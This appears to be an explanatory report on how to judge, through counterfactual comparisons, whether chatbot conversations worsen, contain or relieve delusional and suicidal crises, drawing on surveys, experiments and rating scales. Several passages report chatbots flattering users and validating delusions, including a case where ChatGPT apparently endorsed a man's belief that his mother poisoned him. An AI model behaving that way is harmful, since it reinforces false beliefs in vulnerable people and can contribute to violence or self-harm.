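# Assessing whether chatbots worsen or relieve delusional and suicidal crises

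## What it means for a conversation to worsen, contain or relieve distress

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer messages in everyday language. They run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and reply by predicting what is likely to come next. People use them for homework and spreadsheets, and to talk about fear, loneliness, odd experiences and the wish to die. Some of these users later become delusional or attempt suicide, while others recover, including some who thank the chatbot.

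Clinicians and journalists now use the term "AI psychosis" when psychotic symptoms appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality, mainly through delusions (fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not shift) or hallucinations (perceptions with no outside source). In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) treat the term as a provisional label, not a diagnosis, and note that delusions appear far more often than hallucinations in the published accounts. The label applies whenever heavy use and symptoms occur together, but it is much harder to establish whether the person would have become just as ill without the chatbot. The same difficulty arises in judging whether a chatbot contributed to a suicidal crisis or a recovery.

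### Who turns to a chatbot in distress

Psychotherapy patients fairly often consult chatbots about their mental health. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, questioned 812 outpatients at a German university clinic between October 2025 and March 2026, and 245 of them (30.1%) had done so. These users were 35 on average, compared with 44 for the other patients. Most named ChatGPT, and hardly anyone named an app designed for mental health. Patients already in therapy had used chatbots about as often as patients who had never had therapy.

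Crisis use was also common. Of the 197 users who answered a question about it, 121 had turned to a chatbot in what they regarded as a personal crisis, and 82 of them found it unhelpful. One patient described chatting while planning a suicide attempt, "to have someone to talk to". The clinic mostly sees depression, anxiety, eating disorders and the after-effects of trauma, and only five people in the sample had a psychotic disorder, so we can learn almost nothing about delusions from the survey. The "unhelpful" rating is also a judgment of the experience, and patients might give it to a conversation that did nothing, one that made matters worse, or one that kept them occupied during a dangerous hour.

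The main figures for the general public come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of the people active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep), and that 0.15% had conversations that included explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that the first share came to 560,000 people; the second comes to 1.2 million. By early December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg. If the 2025 shares still held, they would now amount to about 840,000 and 1.8 million people a week. That assumption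 is very uncertain, because OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and its users changed.

These conversations are hard to count because they are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 in every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches three-quarters of them flags 30 people correctly. If it also wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else, it adds another 40, for a total of 70 in 100,000. That matches OpenAI's 0.07%, but most of the flagged users are false alarms and the true rate is little more than half the published one. A detector that misses many cases would push the published rate down instead. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

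A weekly share also does not convert easily into a yearly one. If the same people accounted for the 0.15% every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.15%; if each week brought entirely new people, it would approach 7.8%. In the United States, 12.8 million adults, about one in twenty, seriously considered suicide in 2023. The comparison is rough, because planning and intent are narrower than serious thoughts and ChatGPT's users are spread over many countries. Still, numbers of this size could arise if many people were simply bringing existing troubles to ChatGPT. OpenAI's estimates describe the state people are in when they write to ChatGPT, but do not measure how the conversations affect them.

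### How delusions and suicidal crises run without a chatbot

Delusional and suicidal crises both change over time, whether or not anyone intervenes. How firmly someone believes a delusion, and how much it distresses them, can rise and fall from week to week. Some psychotic episodes end within days or weeks, while others last for months or become chronic. Treatment shortens many episodes, and relapse after a good recovery is common. Suicidal crises tend to change faster. The wish to die can vary widely within a day, and the period of acute danger often passes in hours or days, though the thoughts may return. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and most who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

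People who talk to a chatbot at the worst point of a crisis often feel better the following week, while those who talk to one early in a psychotic illness often get worse. Either change could have happened without the conversation.

The content of a delusion is also an unreliable guide to its cause. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) describes how people with psychosis have incorporated the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century. In the internet era, patients have reported that websites, satellites or messaging apps were manipulating them. A man who believes that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission might have believed thirty years earlier that his television had chosen him for it.

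A serious objection to this argument from history is that a chatbot, unlike a television set, answers the user at any hour, often with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Olisaeloka and colleagues contrast this with friends, relatives and clinicians, who may gently challenge a strange belief. They argue that the chatbot's agreement strengthens the belief, the user brings the stronger belief back, and the next reply builds on it. This mechanism is plausible, and it gives good reason to suspect that chatbots can reinforce delusions in a way that earlier technologies could not. But the mechanism alone does not establish how often this happens or how much it adds to an illness already under way.

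Tong and colleagues list four things that a reported case might be:

- a primary psychotic illness for which the chatbot merely supplied the theme
- a psychosis that stress connected with AI set off in a vulnerable person
- an overvalued idea, short of psychosis, that a flattering chatbot reinforced
- a severe mood disorder, such as mania, with delusions that happen to concern AI

They add that these possibilities cannot be reliably told apart from existing reports. If the chatbot supplied only the theme, the person would have had a different delusion of the same severity without it, but if it set off the illness, the person would not have become ill without it, at least for a time.

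### One person, two outcomes

"Taking it away" is a comparison with something that did not happen. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person over the same period without the conversation, or with a different one. Statisticians make the idea exact by giving each person two potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the person's score on some measure of symptoms after talking to the chatbot, and Y(0) the score that the same person would have had, on the same date, without it. The effect of the chatbot on that person is the difference:

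effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

If higher scores are worse, a positive effect is harm and a negative effect is benefit. A clinician can measure Y(1) but not Y(0) for someone who had the conversation, and Y(0) but not Y(1) for someone who didn't. More data about the person cannot supply the missing score, because the events that would have produced it never happened. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

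Below, "worsen", "contain" and "relieve" have fixed meanings that all depend on the missing score. A conversation worsens a person's state if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under the alternative, even if they improved. It contains the distress if the person ends no better off than at the start, but better off than under the alternative. It relieves the distress if the person ends better off than both at the start and under the alternative.

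An invented depression score shows how far these meanings can stray from appearances. Five people all start at 15, and higher is worse.

| Start | With the chatbot | Without it | Change that others see | Effect of the chatbot | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 17 | 20 | 2 points worse | −3 | containment |
| 15 | 12 | 9 | 3 points better | +3 | worsening |
| 15 | 10 | 14 | 5 points better | −4 | relief |
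| 15 | 19 | 16 | 4 points worse | +3 | worsening |
| 15 | 11 | 11 | 4 points better | 0 | no effect |

In the first row, the family sees someone who got worse over a month of talking to a chatbot. They may well blame the chatbot, although the decline would have been more than twice as steep without it. In the second row, everyone sees a recovery, and the user may recommend the chatbot to friends, although the user would have improved twice as much without it. We can tell whether the chatbot helped or harmed only because the table includes an invented "without" column, whose values can't be observed for a real person.

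Containment should be its own category because it may be the best achievable outcome in a suicidal crisis. If acute danger passes within hours, a conversation that keeps someone from getting worse until morning is valuable, even if the person feels no better afterward. Counting only improvements would mean scoring that conversation as a failure.

Each verdict also depends on the period over which distress is measured. Hours of agreeable conversation might lower a frightened person's distress score that evening but reinforce the fear, leaving the score higher a month later than it would otherwise have been. The conversation would then have relieved distress over the evening but worsened it over the month.

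Whether a conversation worsens, contains or relieves distress also depends on what the person would have done without it. They might have slept, phoned a friend, searched the web or seen a therapist, and the answer can reverse depending on which of these the conversation is compared with. Ueda et al. (2026) found that, of 511 US adults who used AI for their mental health and had at some time seen a human professional, 28.4% reported seeing professionals less often since they had started using AI for this purpose. Some of them may have needed fewer visits, but others may have given up treatment that was working, and for them the relevant comparison would be with seeing a therapist.

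### What a count of deaths can establish

Press reports and lawsuits have described users who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot. Because so many people use chatbots, the number of such deaths is weak evidence of how dangerous chatbots are.

The world's suicide rate is near 9 per 100,000 people a year. Apply it to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and suppose that the chatbot has no effect on anyone:

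1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year

That is nearly 300 a day. Because the 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT in a given week, these deaths would occur within about seven days of using it. If only one in a hundred of those who died had written to it about their despair, there would be more than a thousand distressing transcripts a year for relatives to find, even on the assumption that ChatGPT had no effect.

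The estimate is rough because small children don't use chatbots and suicide rates differ widely between countries and age groups. A rate of 6 per 100,000 would lower the figure to 72,000, and a rate of 14, close to that of the United States, would raise it to 168,000. The figure is large at any plausible rate. It also grows with the user base. DoNews gives 900 million weekly users for February 2026, which implies 81,000 deaths a year at the original rate of 9 per 100,000. Ten months of new users would be enough to explain the rise to 108,000, so a growing number of reported cases need not mean that chatbots have become more dangerous.

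None of this shows that chatbots are harmless. If they raised their users' risk of suicide by 5%, about 5,400 more people would die each year, but nobody could detect the increase by counting deaths. It is smaller than the uncertainty in the baseline and less than 1% of the roughly 740,000 suicides that the same rate implies worldwide. A 5% reduction would be just as hard to detect in the totals, and harder to notice case by case, because a prevented death doesn't lead to an inquest or a lawsuit. Chatbots could also cause 5,400 deaths and prevent 5,400 others, which would leave the total at 108,000.

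A few dozen known deaths among a billion users don't show that the risk is tiny. The known deaths are the ones that a family, a lawyer or a journalist happened to connect with a chatbot, and nobody knows what fraction of the relevant deaths they make up. The number of known cases is therefore hardly any evidence, though individual cases may still provide some in what the chatbot wrote and what the person did next.

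### Confounding, reverse causation and regression to the mean

If a person's missing outcome can never be seen, researchers have to find a stand-in for it. One candidate is the outcome of people who did not use a chatbot. The trouble with this choice can be written down exactly. The difference between the average score of users and the average score of non-users is the sum of two parts:

- the average effect of the chatbot on its users
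- the gap between what users would have scored without the chatbot and what non-users actually scored

Only the chatbot's effect is of interest, and the raw difference between users and non-users does not show how much of the gap would have existed without the chatbot. Suppose that users average 16 on the depression score and non-users average 10. The chatbot appears to have worsened users' scores by 6 points. But if users would have averaged 18 without it, the chatbot improved their scores by 2 points, and the 8-point gap that would have existed anyway hid this benefit.

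Confounding is one source of such a gap. It occurs when something else affects both chatbot use and the outcome. For example, a drug that keeps people awake gives them more time to spend with a chatbot, and both the drug and the lost sleep can help bring on mania or psychosis. Heavy users would then have more psychotic episodes than light users even if the conversations had no effect. Olisaeloka and colleagues summarise the case of a 26-year-old woman who became ill after immersive chatbot use, and whose clinicians also recorded sleep deprivation and a prescribed stimulant. Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured, but sleep, drug use and loneliness often go unmeasured.

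In reverse causation, the worsening state drives the chatbot use. For example, someone in the first stage of a psychotic illness might feel anxious without knowing why and start asking a chatbot about it. Tong and colleagues report that in most cases anxiety, low mood and irritability precede the first delusions or hallucinations by two to four weeks. The chat log would then show weeks of intense conversation followed by a delusion, just as it would if the chatbot had caused the delusion. To rule out reverse causation, researchers would have to establish that the conversations began before the illness, not just before the delusion, and the start of the illness is much harder to date. Causation can also run in both directions, with early symptoms driving a person to a chatbot that then makes the symptoms worse.

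The other obvious stand-in is the person's own score at the start. This avoids comparing different people, but it assumes that without the chatbot nothing would have changed, and for conditions that fluctuate this is wrong in a predictable direction. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people measured at a bad moment to score better later without any treatment. Its usual size is easy to work out. If a group's average and spread stay the same from one measurement to the next, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of r, then

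expected later score = average + r × (first score − average)

If scores average 10 and correlate at 0.6 between two occasions, people who score 20 on the first will score 16 on the second, on average. This 4-point improvement would occur without any help, but it would be attributed to a chatbot they started using on the day they scored 20.

Companies can make the same mistake with their own data. Anthropic found that people who sought counselling, coaching, companionship or relationship advice from Claude typically expressed more positive feelings as the conversation went on, and took this as a sign that Claude does not reinforce negative patterns. That may be true, but people tend to start such conversations when they feel bad, and some would have felt a little better half an hour later if they had written the same words in a diary.

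## Choosing what the chatbot is compared with

Instead of using a chatbot, a person might have written in a diary, phoned a sister or lain awake until four. The same chatbot conversation can look helpful compared with one of these and harmful compared with another. Ben Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the choice of alternative can change whether a chatbot's effect is harmful or beneficial, as well as how large it is. Similarly, the same drug may do better than a placebo in one trial and worse than an existing treatment in the next.

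Tappin considers some comparisons more useful than others. Anyone who wants to know what chatbots do to individuals and society should compare them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. That alternative depends on the user and is usually unknown. Researchers pick a comparator, such as a waiting list or a stranger in a chat room, and we learn about a given user only so far as it resembles what that user would have done.

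The choice of comparator may not change whether a chatbot helped or harmed a particular person. If a chatbot talks a man into a delusional belief that he would not have formed from talking to friends, reading websites or losing sleep, it has harmed him compared with any realistic alternative. Researchers have to find out case by case how often the comparator changes the answer.

### The objection from defective products

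One reply is that some products are defective whatever they replace. A car with bad brakes is defective even if its owner would otherwise have ridden a motorcycle. Similarly, a chatbot that assures a frightened man that his neighbours are spying on him is faulty even if he would otherwise have found a forum full of people who agreed with him. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, where they treat sycophancy as a distinct category of harm and suggest that regulators could require audits of a model's behaviour before release. Auditors could judge the chatbot's replies without estimating what users would have done instead.

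The reply is sound as a claim about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whether users end up worse off. The motorcyclist who switches to the car may well be safer, even with its bad brakes. The recall is still right because the manufacturer could have fitted good brakes, a reason that compares the car with a properly built version of itself. American courts often judge faulty designs this way, asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A verdict that a chatbot is defective therefore usually rests on a comparison with a safer version of the same model. Such a verdict can be correct even if most users are better off than they would have been with nothing.

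A safer version of a chatbot only helps people who keep using it. Participants in two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to a sycophantic chatbot than to a disapproving one. If the safer version drives some users away, the effect on them depends on where they go next, and a developer who studies only the remaining users will miss this effect.

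### Which decision each comparator informs

People who have to decide something about chatbots face different alternatives, so they need different comparisons.

| Comparator | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| No support: life goes on and the person tells no one | A regulator's, on restricting access for people who have nobody else |
| Rumination: going over the same painful thoughts alone | A user's, late at night, on whether to open the app |
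| Web search | A user's, on where to take a frightening question |
| Online stranger | A user's, on whether to try a peer-support forum |
| Friend | A user's, and a clinician's when advising a patient whom to confide in |
| Crisis line | A developer's, on when to direct users to one, and a regulator's, on whether to require it |
| Waiting list | A clinician's, on what to offer people who are queuing for treatment |
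| Therapist | A clinician's, on whether a chatbot could take over some of the work |
| Safer version of the same model | A developer's, on what to release, and a regulator's, on whether the release was acceptable |

Having no support, ruminating and being on a waiting list are easy to confuse as comparisons. A person with no support may fall asleep or watch a film, and both are probably better than ruminating. A person on a waiting list may feel worse because they know that help exists but hasn't arrived, which is a common criticism of therapy-chatbot trials that use waiting lists.

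A chatbot's developer controls only whether a crisis line's number appears, so a fair test of a referral has to count everyone who saw the number, including those who closed the window. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis help to 89.1% of them, but these suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. These are correlations between remembered events, so they are weak evidence that either kind of suggestion works.

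The choice of comparison can also matter in court. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive systems that cause people to take harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that defines "otherwise". It could mean no AI, a different version of the same AI, or the other sources the person might have consulted, and a court could reach opposite verdicts depending on which it chose.

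### Flattery against disapproval

Cheng and colleagues compared two versions of a chatbot in three experiments, published in *Science* in March 2026. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict with someone in their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a sycophantic model, which endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial chatbots do, and half got a model that disapproved. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair matters, for example by apologising. Those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make repairs than those who had talked to the disapproving one.

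In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being at fault in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The gaps were wider in these experiments, at 2.04 and 1.53 points on being in the right and 1.45 and 1.03 points on willingness to repair. In one of them, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. Those participants trusted the reply more, but flattery swayed them as much as it swayed the others.

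This is good evidence about the effects of flattery relative to disapproval, which is useful to a developer choosing between the two. It is much less useful to someone choosing between a flattering chatbot and a friend, because few friends are as disapproving as a non-sycophantic model can be. Tappin points out that in one experiment this model had instructions to view the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

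The live-chat results correspond to averages of roughly 5.2 with the flattering model and 4.2 with the disapproving one. If people who talked to a friend would have averaged 4.2, flattery would account for the whole gap. If they would have averaged 5.2, the flattering model would have had the same effect as a friend, and the whole gap would come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. The experiments can't distinguish these cases because no group talked to a friend or to a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found a neutral version hard to build because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

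The same doubt applies to their best-known figure, that chatbots across 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The humans were largely Reddit users and advice columnists, and a spouse might agree with the user as readily as a chatbot does, or more so.

None of this evidence comes from crises. In a preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit participants' distress. A single flattering conversation can shift someone's judgment of a quarrel, which makes it more plausible that months of flattery could strengthen a delusion, but the experiments did not test that.

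### A chatbot, a stranger, YouTube or nothing

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a wider range of alternatives. In April 2023, online workers spent 15 minutes interacting with a companion chatbot built on GPT-3 (an early OpenAI model), interacting with an anonymous stranger, watching YouTube, or sitting alone without a device. They rated their loneliness out of 100 before and after. The last column below is the chatbot group's change minus each other group's change, so a negative number favours the chatbot.

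| Activity | People | Before | After | Change | Chatbot relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 | |
| Stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 | +0.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 | −3.7 |
| Alone with thoughts | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 | −11.7 |

Loneliness in the chatbot group fell by 6.8 points, whichever group it is compared with. That looks like a large benefit compared with sitting alone, a modest one compared with YouTube, and none compared with interacting with a stranger. The people sitting alone were told to do nothing, which is unusual in ordinary life, and their increase in loneliness accounts for over 40% of the largest effect.

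The results are less certain than the table suggests. The groups were small and started at different levels. Participants waiting for a stranger got a chatbot posing as a human if they didn't find one within a minute, so assignment to a human partner was not fully random. The researchers also recruited 601 people but excluded about half for failing comprehension checks. Tappin warns that dropping people based on questions asked after the session can bias the result, though De Freitas and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept people who had failed the main check.

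A year later they ran a week-long version with a companion built on the newer GPT-4. Each day, 314 people chatted with it for 15 minutes, while 362 others only reported how lonely they were. The chatbot users' average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely after chatting than the other group. Loneliness gradually declined over the week in both groups, so there is little sign that the daily relief accumulated.

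An experiment with 1,381 people compared versions of one model, as a developer would. Fifteen minutes with GPT-4 lowered loneliness by 8.7 points when the model acted as a caring companion and by 2.1 when it acted as a formal assistant. When it could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, loneliness barely changed.

Comparisons with journaling produced conflicting results. Tappin describes another of the group's experiments, in which talking to GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than a journaling exercise. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, followed university students for two weeks while they texted daily with a supportive chatbot, texted daily with a first-year student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*,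 the chatbot users were in a less negative mood after chatting than the journal writers were after writing. But by day 15, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is how long the contact lasted. A chatbot and a stranger may do equally well for fifteen minutes, but over two weeks a stranger can become an acquaintance who also needs something from you. Li suspects the chatbot fell short because people could only receive support from it, not give it. The first fifteen minutes might matter more for a suicidal person, but these researchers studied loneliness and did not recruit people for being in crisis. An ethics committee would not let them assign suicidal people to a comparison group that sits alone with their thoughts.

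### Finding out what people would have done

Suppose we knew a chatbot's effect against every alternative. We would still need to know how many users would have chosen each one, because the average effect is a weighted sum:

average effect = sum over alternatives of (share of users who would have chosen it × effect on those users)

A chatbot's average effect depends on what its users would have done without it. In a hypothetical example, using the chatbot changes a depression score by −4 points compared with ruminating, +2 compared with seeing a friend and +4 compared with seeing a therapist, where negative numbers are improvements. If 50% of users would otherwise have ruminated, 30% would have seen a friend and 20% a therapist, the average effect is −0.6, a small benefit. If those shares are 30%, 40% and 30%, the average is +0.8, a small harm.

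Surveys are the cheapest way to estimate these shares. In Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* (2025), 74% of 353 people who had used AI for emotional support said they would have someone else to talk to if they lost the chatbot. This included 53% who named friends and family and 22% who named a professional they saw routinely. Another 17% said they had nobody. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a study of 4,641 people in seven countries, married people and the better-off were more likely to turn to AI for emotional support, which also suggests that many users have alternatives.

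People who have someone to talk to may still not talk to them. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, where about half of the participants had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, 40.1% said they used AI because they had no one they trusted. A larger share, 62.4%, said they did not want to burden or worry another person. Most participants were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication, yet 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared being hospitalized because nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's.

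Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) also reports that 39% of Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes have told it things they would not tell other people. In interviews for Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?*, some users described telling a chatbot things they kept even from a therapist. For these disclosures, the realistic comparison is with telling no one, even if the person has a therapist and a devoted family.

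People who would otherwise have told no one at first might still have told someone later, though. Someone who tells a chatbot tonight might otherwise have told a sister after three more bad nights. Varadarajan and colleagues raise a related possibility, that people who keep taking their troubles to AI have fewer chances to learn that others would respond with care. Talking to the chatbot could therefore be better this week than telling no one, but worse than the conversation with the sister that it postponed.

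About 33 of the survey's participants (16.3%) used AI as their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The survey can't show whether the chatbot replaced other support or whether these people already had none.

Time-use diaries can get closer to an answer because people record what they did that day instead of guessing what they would have done. If someone's chatting rises from nothing to 40 minutes a day while their sleep falls by 30, most of that time probably came from sleep, and for a person prone to mania, the lost sleep may matter as much as anything the chatbot says. Researchers can also prompt people by phone several times a day to report what they are doing and how they feel. Studies of what social media displaces use both methods, along with trials in which people stop using a product for a while.

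Usage data are more exact about timing. Someone who messages a chatbot at three in the morning could not have turned to most friends or any ordinary clinic, but could have called a crisis line, searched the web or lain awake. Records of online activity can also show whether people search less as they chat more. But as Tappin notes, these records miss anything people would have done offline, which includes most of the alternatives that matter in a crisis.

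Clinicians can ask patients directly, and questions about actual events are likely to work better than hypothetical ones. They can ask what the patient did on the last bad night before they had a chatbot, whom they now call less often, and whether they have told the chatbot anything they have told nobody else. Relatives often can't answer these questions. Attack of the Fanboy reports a survey of people aged 12 to 21 by RAND, an American research institute, in which 63% said they had told no one that they were using AI in this way.

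### When the alternatives change too

All these methods describe the alternatives people have now, but chatbots may be changing those alternatives. In the same report, the share of young people who used AI when distressed rose from about 13% in early 2025 to 19% that November. Tappin suggests that once nearly everyone has a chatbot, the friend you would have called may be busy talking to their own. A web search may open with an AI-written answer, and a stranger on a forum may paste in a chatbot's reply. But waits for therapy could get shorter if people with milder troubles leave the queue.

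Suppose a woman uses a chatbot for a month and ends with a depression score of 13, but would have scored 11 if she had talked to her friends instead. The chatbot has left her 2 points worse off. Some years later, her friends have lost the habit of long phone calls, and she would score 14 without the chatbot. If she still scores 13 with it, the chatbot now leaves her 1 point better off, and she is right to keep using it, even though she was better off before she or her friends had chatbots.

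Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one person's outcome depends on what other people receive. A trial that gives chatbots to some individuals and withholds them from others would detect the 1-point benefit but miss the loss of the friends. To detect that loss, researchers would have to compare whole schools or towns where chatbots are common with similar ones where they are rare, which are getting harder to find.

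### One chatbot, six comparators

In the invented table below, Ana and Omar both start the month at 15 on the depression score and talk to the same chatbot. Ana ends at 13 and Omar at 16. The example needs two people because changing the comparator doesn't change whether a person improved. A different comparator can change Ana's result from relief to worsening, or Omar's from containment to worsening, but it can't change relief to containment.

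| Comparator | Ana would have ended at | Verdict for Ana | Omar would have ended at | Verdict for Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumination alone | 17 | relieved | 20 | contained |
| Web search | 15 | relieved | 18 | contained |
| Online stranger | 13 | no effect | 16 | no effect |
| Safer version of the chatbot | 12 | worsened | 15 | worsened |
| Friend | 11 | worsened | 14 | worsened |
| Therapist | 9 | worsened | 12 | worsened |

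If Omar would otherwise have told nobody and gone over his troubles alone, the first row applies to him, and taking the chatbot away would leave him 4 points worse off. His doctor may be able to get him a therapist this week. The last row would then be a real option, and staying with the chatbot alone would leave him 4 points worse off than seeing the therapist.

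## Choosing outcomes, and why an average can hide people who were harmed

The verdicts on Ana and Omar were each based on a single depression score. One score is rarely enough in a delusional or suicidal crisis, because a person can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. If a chatbot calms a frightened man by agreeing that his neighbours are watching him, his distress may fall while his delusion becomes stronger. Researchers who measured only distress would conclude that the chatbot had helped him.

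### Measuring a delusion

Researchers usually rate a delusion on conviction (how sure the person is), preoccupation (how much they think about it), distress, and disruption to behaviour. These ratings don't always vary together. In *Delusional Distress is Associated With Emotion Dysregulation in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, people who had more trouble managing their emotions were more distressed by their delusions and more preoccupied with them, but not significantly more convinced of them.

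Trials of psychological therapy often use the delusion part of the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales (PSYRATS). It has six ratings from 0 to 4: two for preoccupation, two for distress, one for conviction and one for disruption to the person's life. The total can improve even when the person becomes more convinced of the delusion. Suppose the frightened man's two distress ratings each fall from 3 to 1 after a month of comforting agreement, while his conviction rises from 3 to 4. His total falls by 3 points, which a trial would record as an improvement, even though he is now certain that his neighbours are spying on him.

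A broader scale can miss much of a change in delusions. The pilot study *Targeting Recovery in Persistent Persecutory Delusions* tested a psychological therapy with 11 patients. The effect size, which is the change relative to the spread of scores, was 1.5 for conviction and 2.2 for distress, but only 0.8 on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a general interview about psychotic and other psychiatric symptoms.

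PSYRATS is also less suited to studying chatbots because most chatbot users have no psychotic illness. *Symptom Dimensions of the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales in Psychosis* points out that its questions may not match the experiences of people without one. The Peters Delusions Inventory suits them better. It lists 21 unusual ideas, such as that things in magazines or on television were written especially for you, and people rate their distress, preoccupation and conviction for each idea they accept. But some researchers average these ratings over the accepted ideas, as in *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*. If a user holds one idea with a conviction of 5 and then picks up another with a conviction of 2, their average falls to 3.5, so the score improves because they have more delusional ideas.

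Neither scale has a separate rating for acting on a belief, which is often what matters most to other people. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT appeared to validate his belief that she had poisoned him. They also warn that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least, while people with very disordered thinking may be no danger to anyone. Researchers therefore need to ask patients and relatives about specific acts, such as confronting a neighbour, leaving a job or stopping medication.

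Hospital admission is easier to count because hospitals already record it, but it misses many relapses. *The Association between the Mental Health Nurse-to-Registered Nurse Ratio and Patient Outcomes* cites a study of 200 people with schizophrenia, 104 of whom relapsed within a year of leaving hospital. Only 78 of the 104 were readmitted because their symptoms had worsened. Admission also depends on local services and circumstances, not just on how ill someone is. But the records used in *Factors associated with involuntary psychiatric hospitalization in Portugal* didn't include how severe patients' symptoms were or how local care was organised.

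A hospital admission isn't always a bad outcome. If a chatbot persuades a woman in the first weeks of psychosis to go to a clinic, she may be admitted, but her illness may also be shorter. She may avoid admission because a chatbot helped her hide her symptoms, and stay ill for longer as a result.

### Measuring suicide risk

Suicidal outcomes run from ideation (thoughts of suicide) through planning and attempts to death. Each measure covers only part of this range.

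| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Question 9 of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire | How often the person has had thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks | Whether they intend to act or have a plan |
| Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation | 19 ratings of the wish to die, intent and preparation | New attempts, which do not count towards the score |
| Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale | Five grades of ideation, up to a specific plan with intent, and a separate record of attempts and preparations | Anything the person conceals from the interviewer |
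| Hospital records | Self-harm that led to treatment | Untreated attempts, and often whether the person meant to die |
| Death certificates | Deaths that a coroner or doctor classified as suicide | Suicides recorded as accidents or as undetermined |

Ideation is the easiest of these outcomes to study because it is the most common. In the United States in 2023, 12.8 million adults seriously considered suicide, about 3.7 million made a plan, and 1.5 million attempted suicide. About 49,000 people of all ages died by suicide. A trial with a few hundred participants can detect a fall in ideation, but it will probably record only a handful of attempts and no deaths.

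Suicide attempts don't necessarily fall when suicidal ideation does, because the people whose ideation falls may not be the people who were going to make an attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people with suicidal thoughts use a chatbot.

| Group | People | Change in ideation score | Attempts without the chatbot | Attempts with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild ideation | 900 | −3 | 9 | 6 |
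| Severe ideation | 100 | +2 | 20 | 30 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | −2.5 | 29 | 36 |

The average ideation score falls by 2.5 points, while attempts rise by about a quarter.

Ideation and attempts also have partly different causes. Alcohol, impulsiveness and being alone can all make an attempt more likely, even when thoughts of suicide have not grown stronger. A chatbot could prevent an attempt by persuading a user to spend the night at a friend's house, even if their thoughts of suicide stay the same. Another could ease the thoughts a little but discourage the user from telling anyone about them, so nobody would know to step in when the thoughts grew stronger again.

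Timing adds to the problem, because an interviewer who calls every fortnight may reach someone on two calm days and miss the dangerous night between them. The safest course is to treat ideation and behaviour as separate outcomes. Mehlum, Dibaj and colleagues (2026) did so in *Adult life outcomes for adolescents 12.4 years after dialectical behavior therapy*, a follow-up of adolescents from a trial of a therapy for repeated self-harm. They reached 61 of the original 77, and the other 16 may have fared quite differently.

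### Trajectories and early signs

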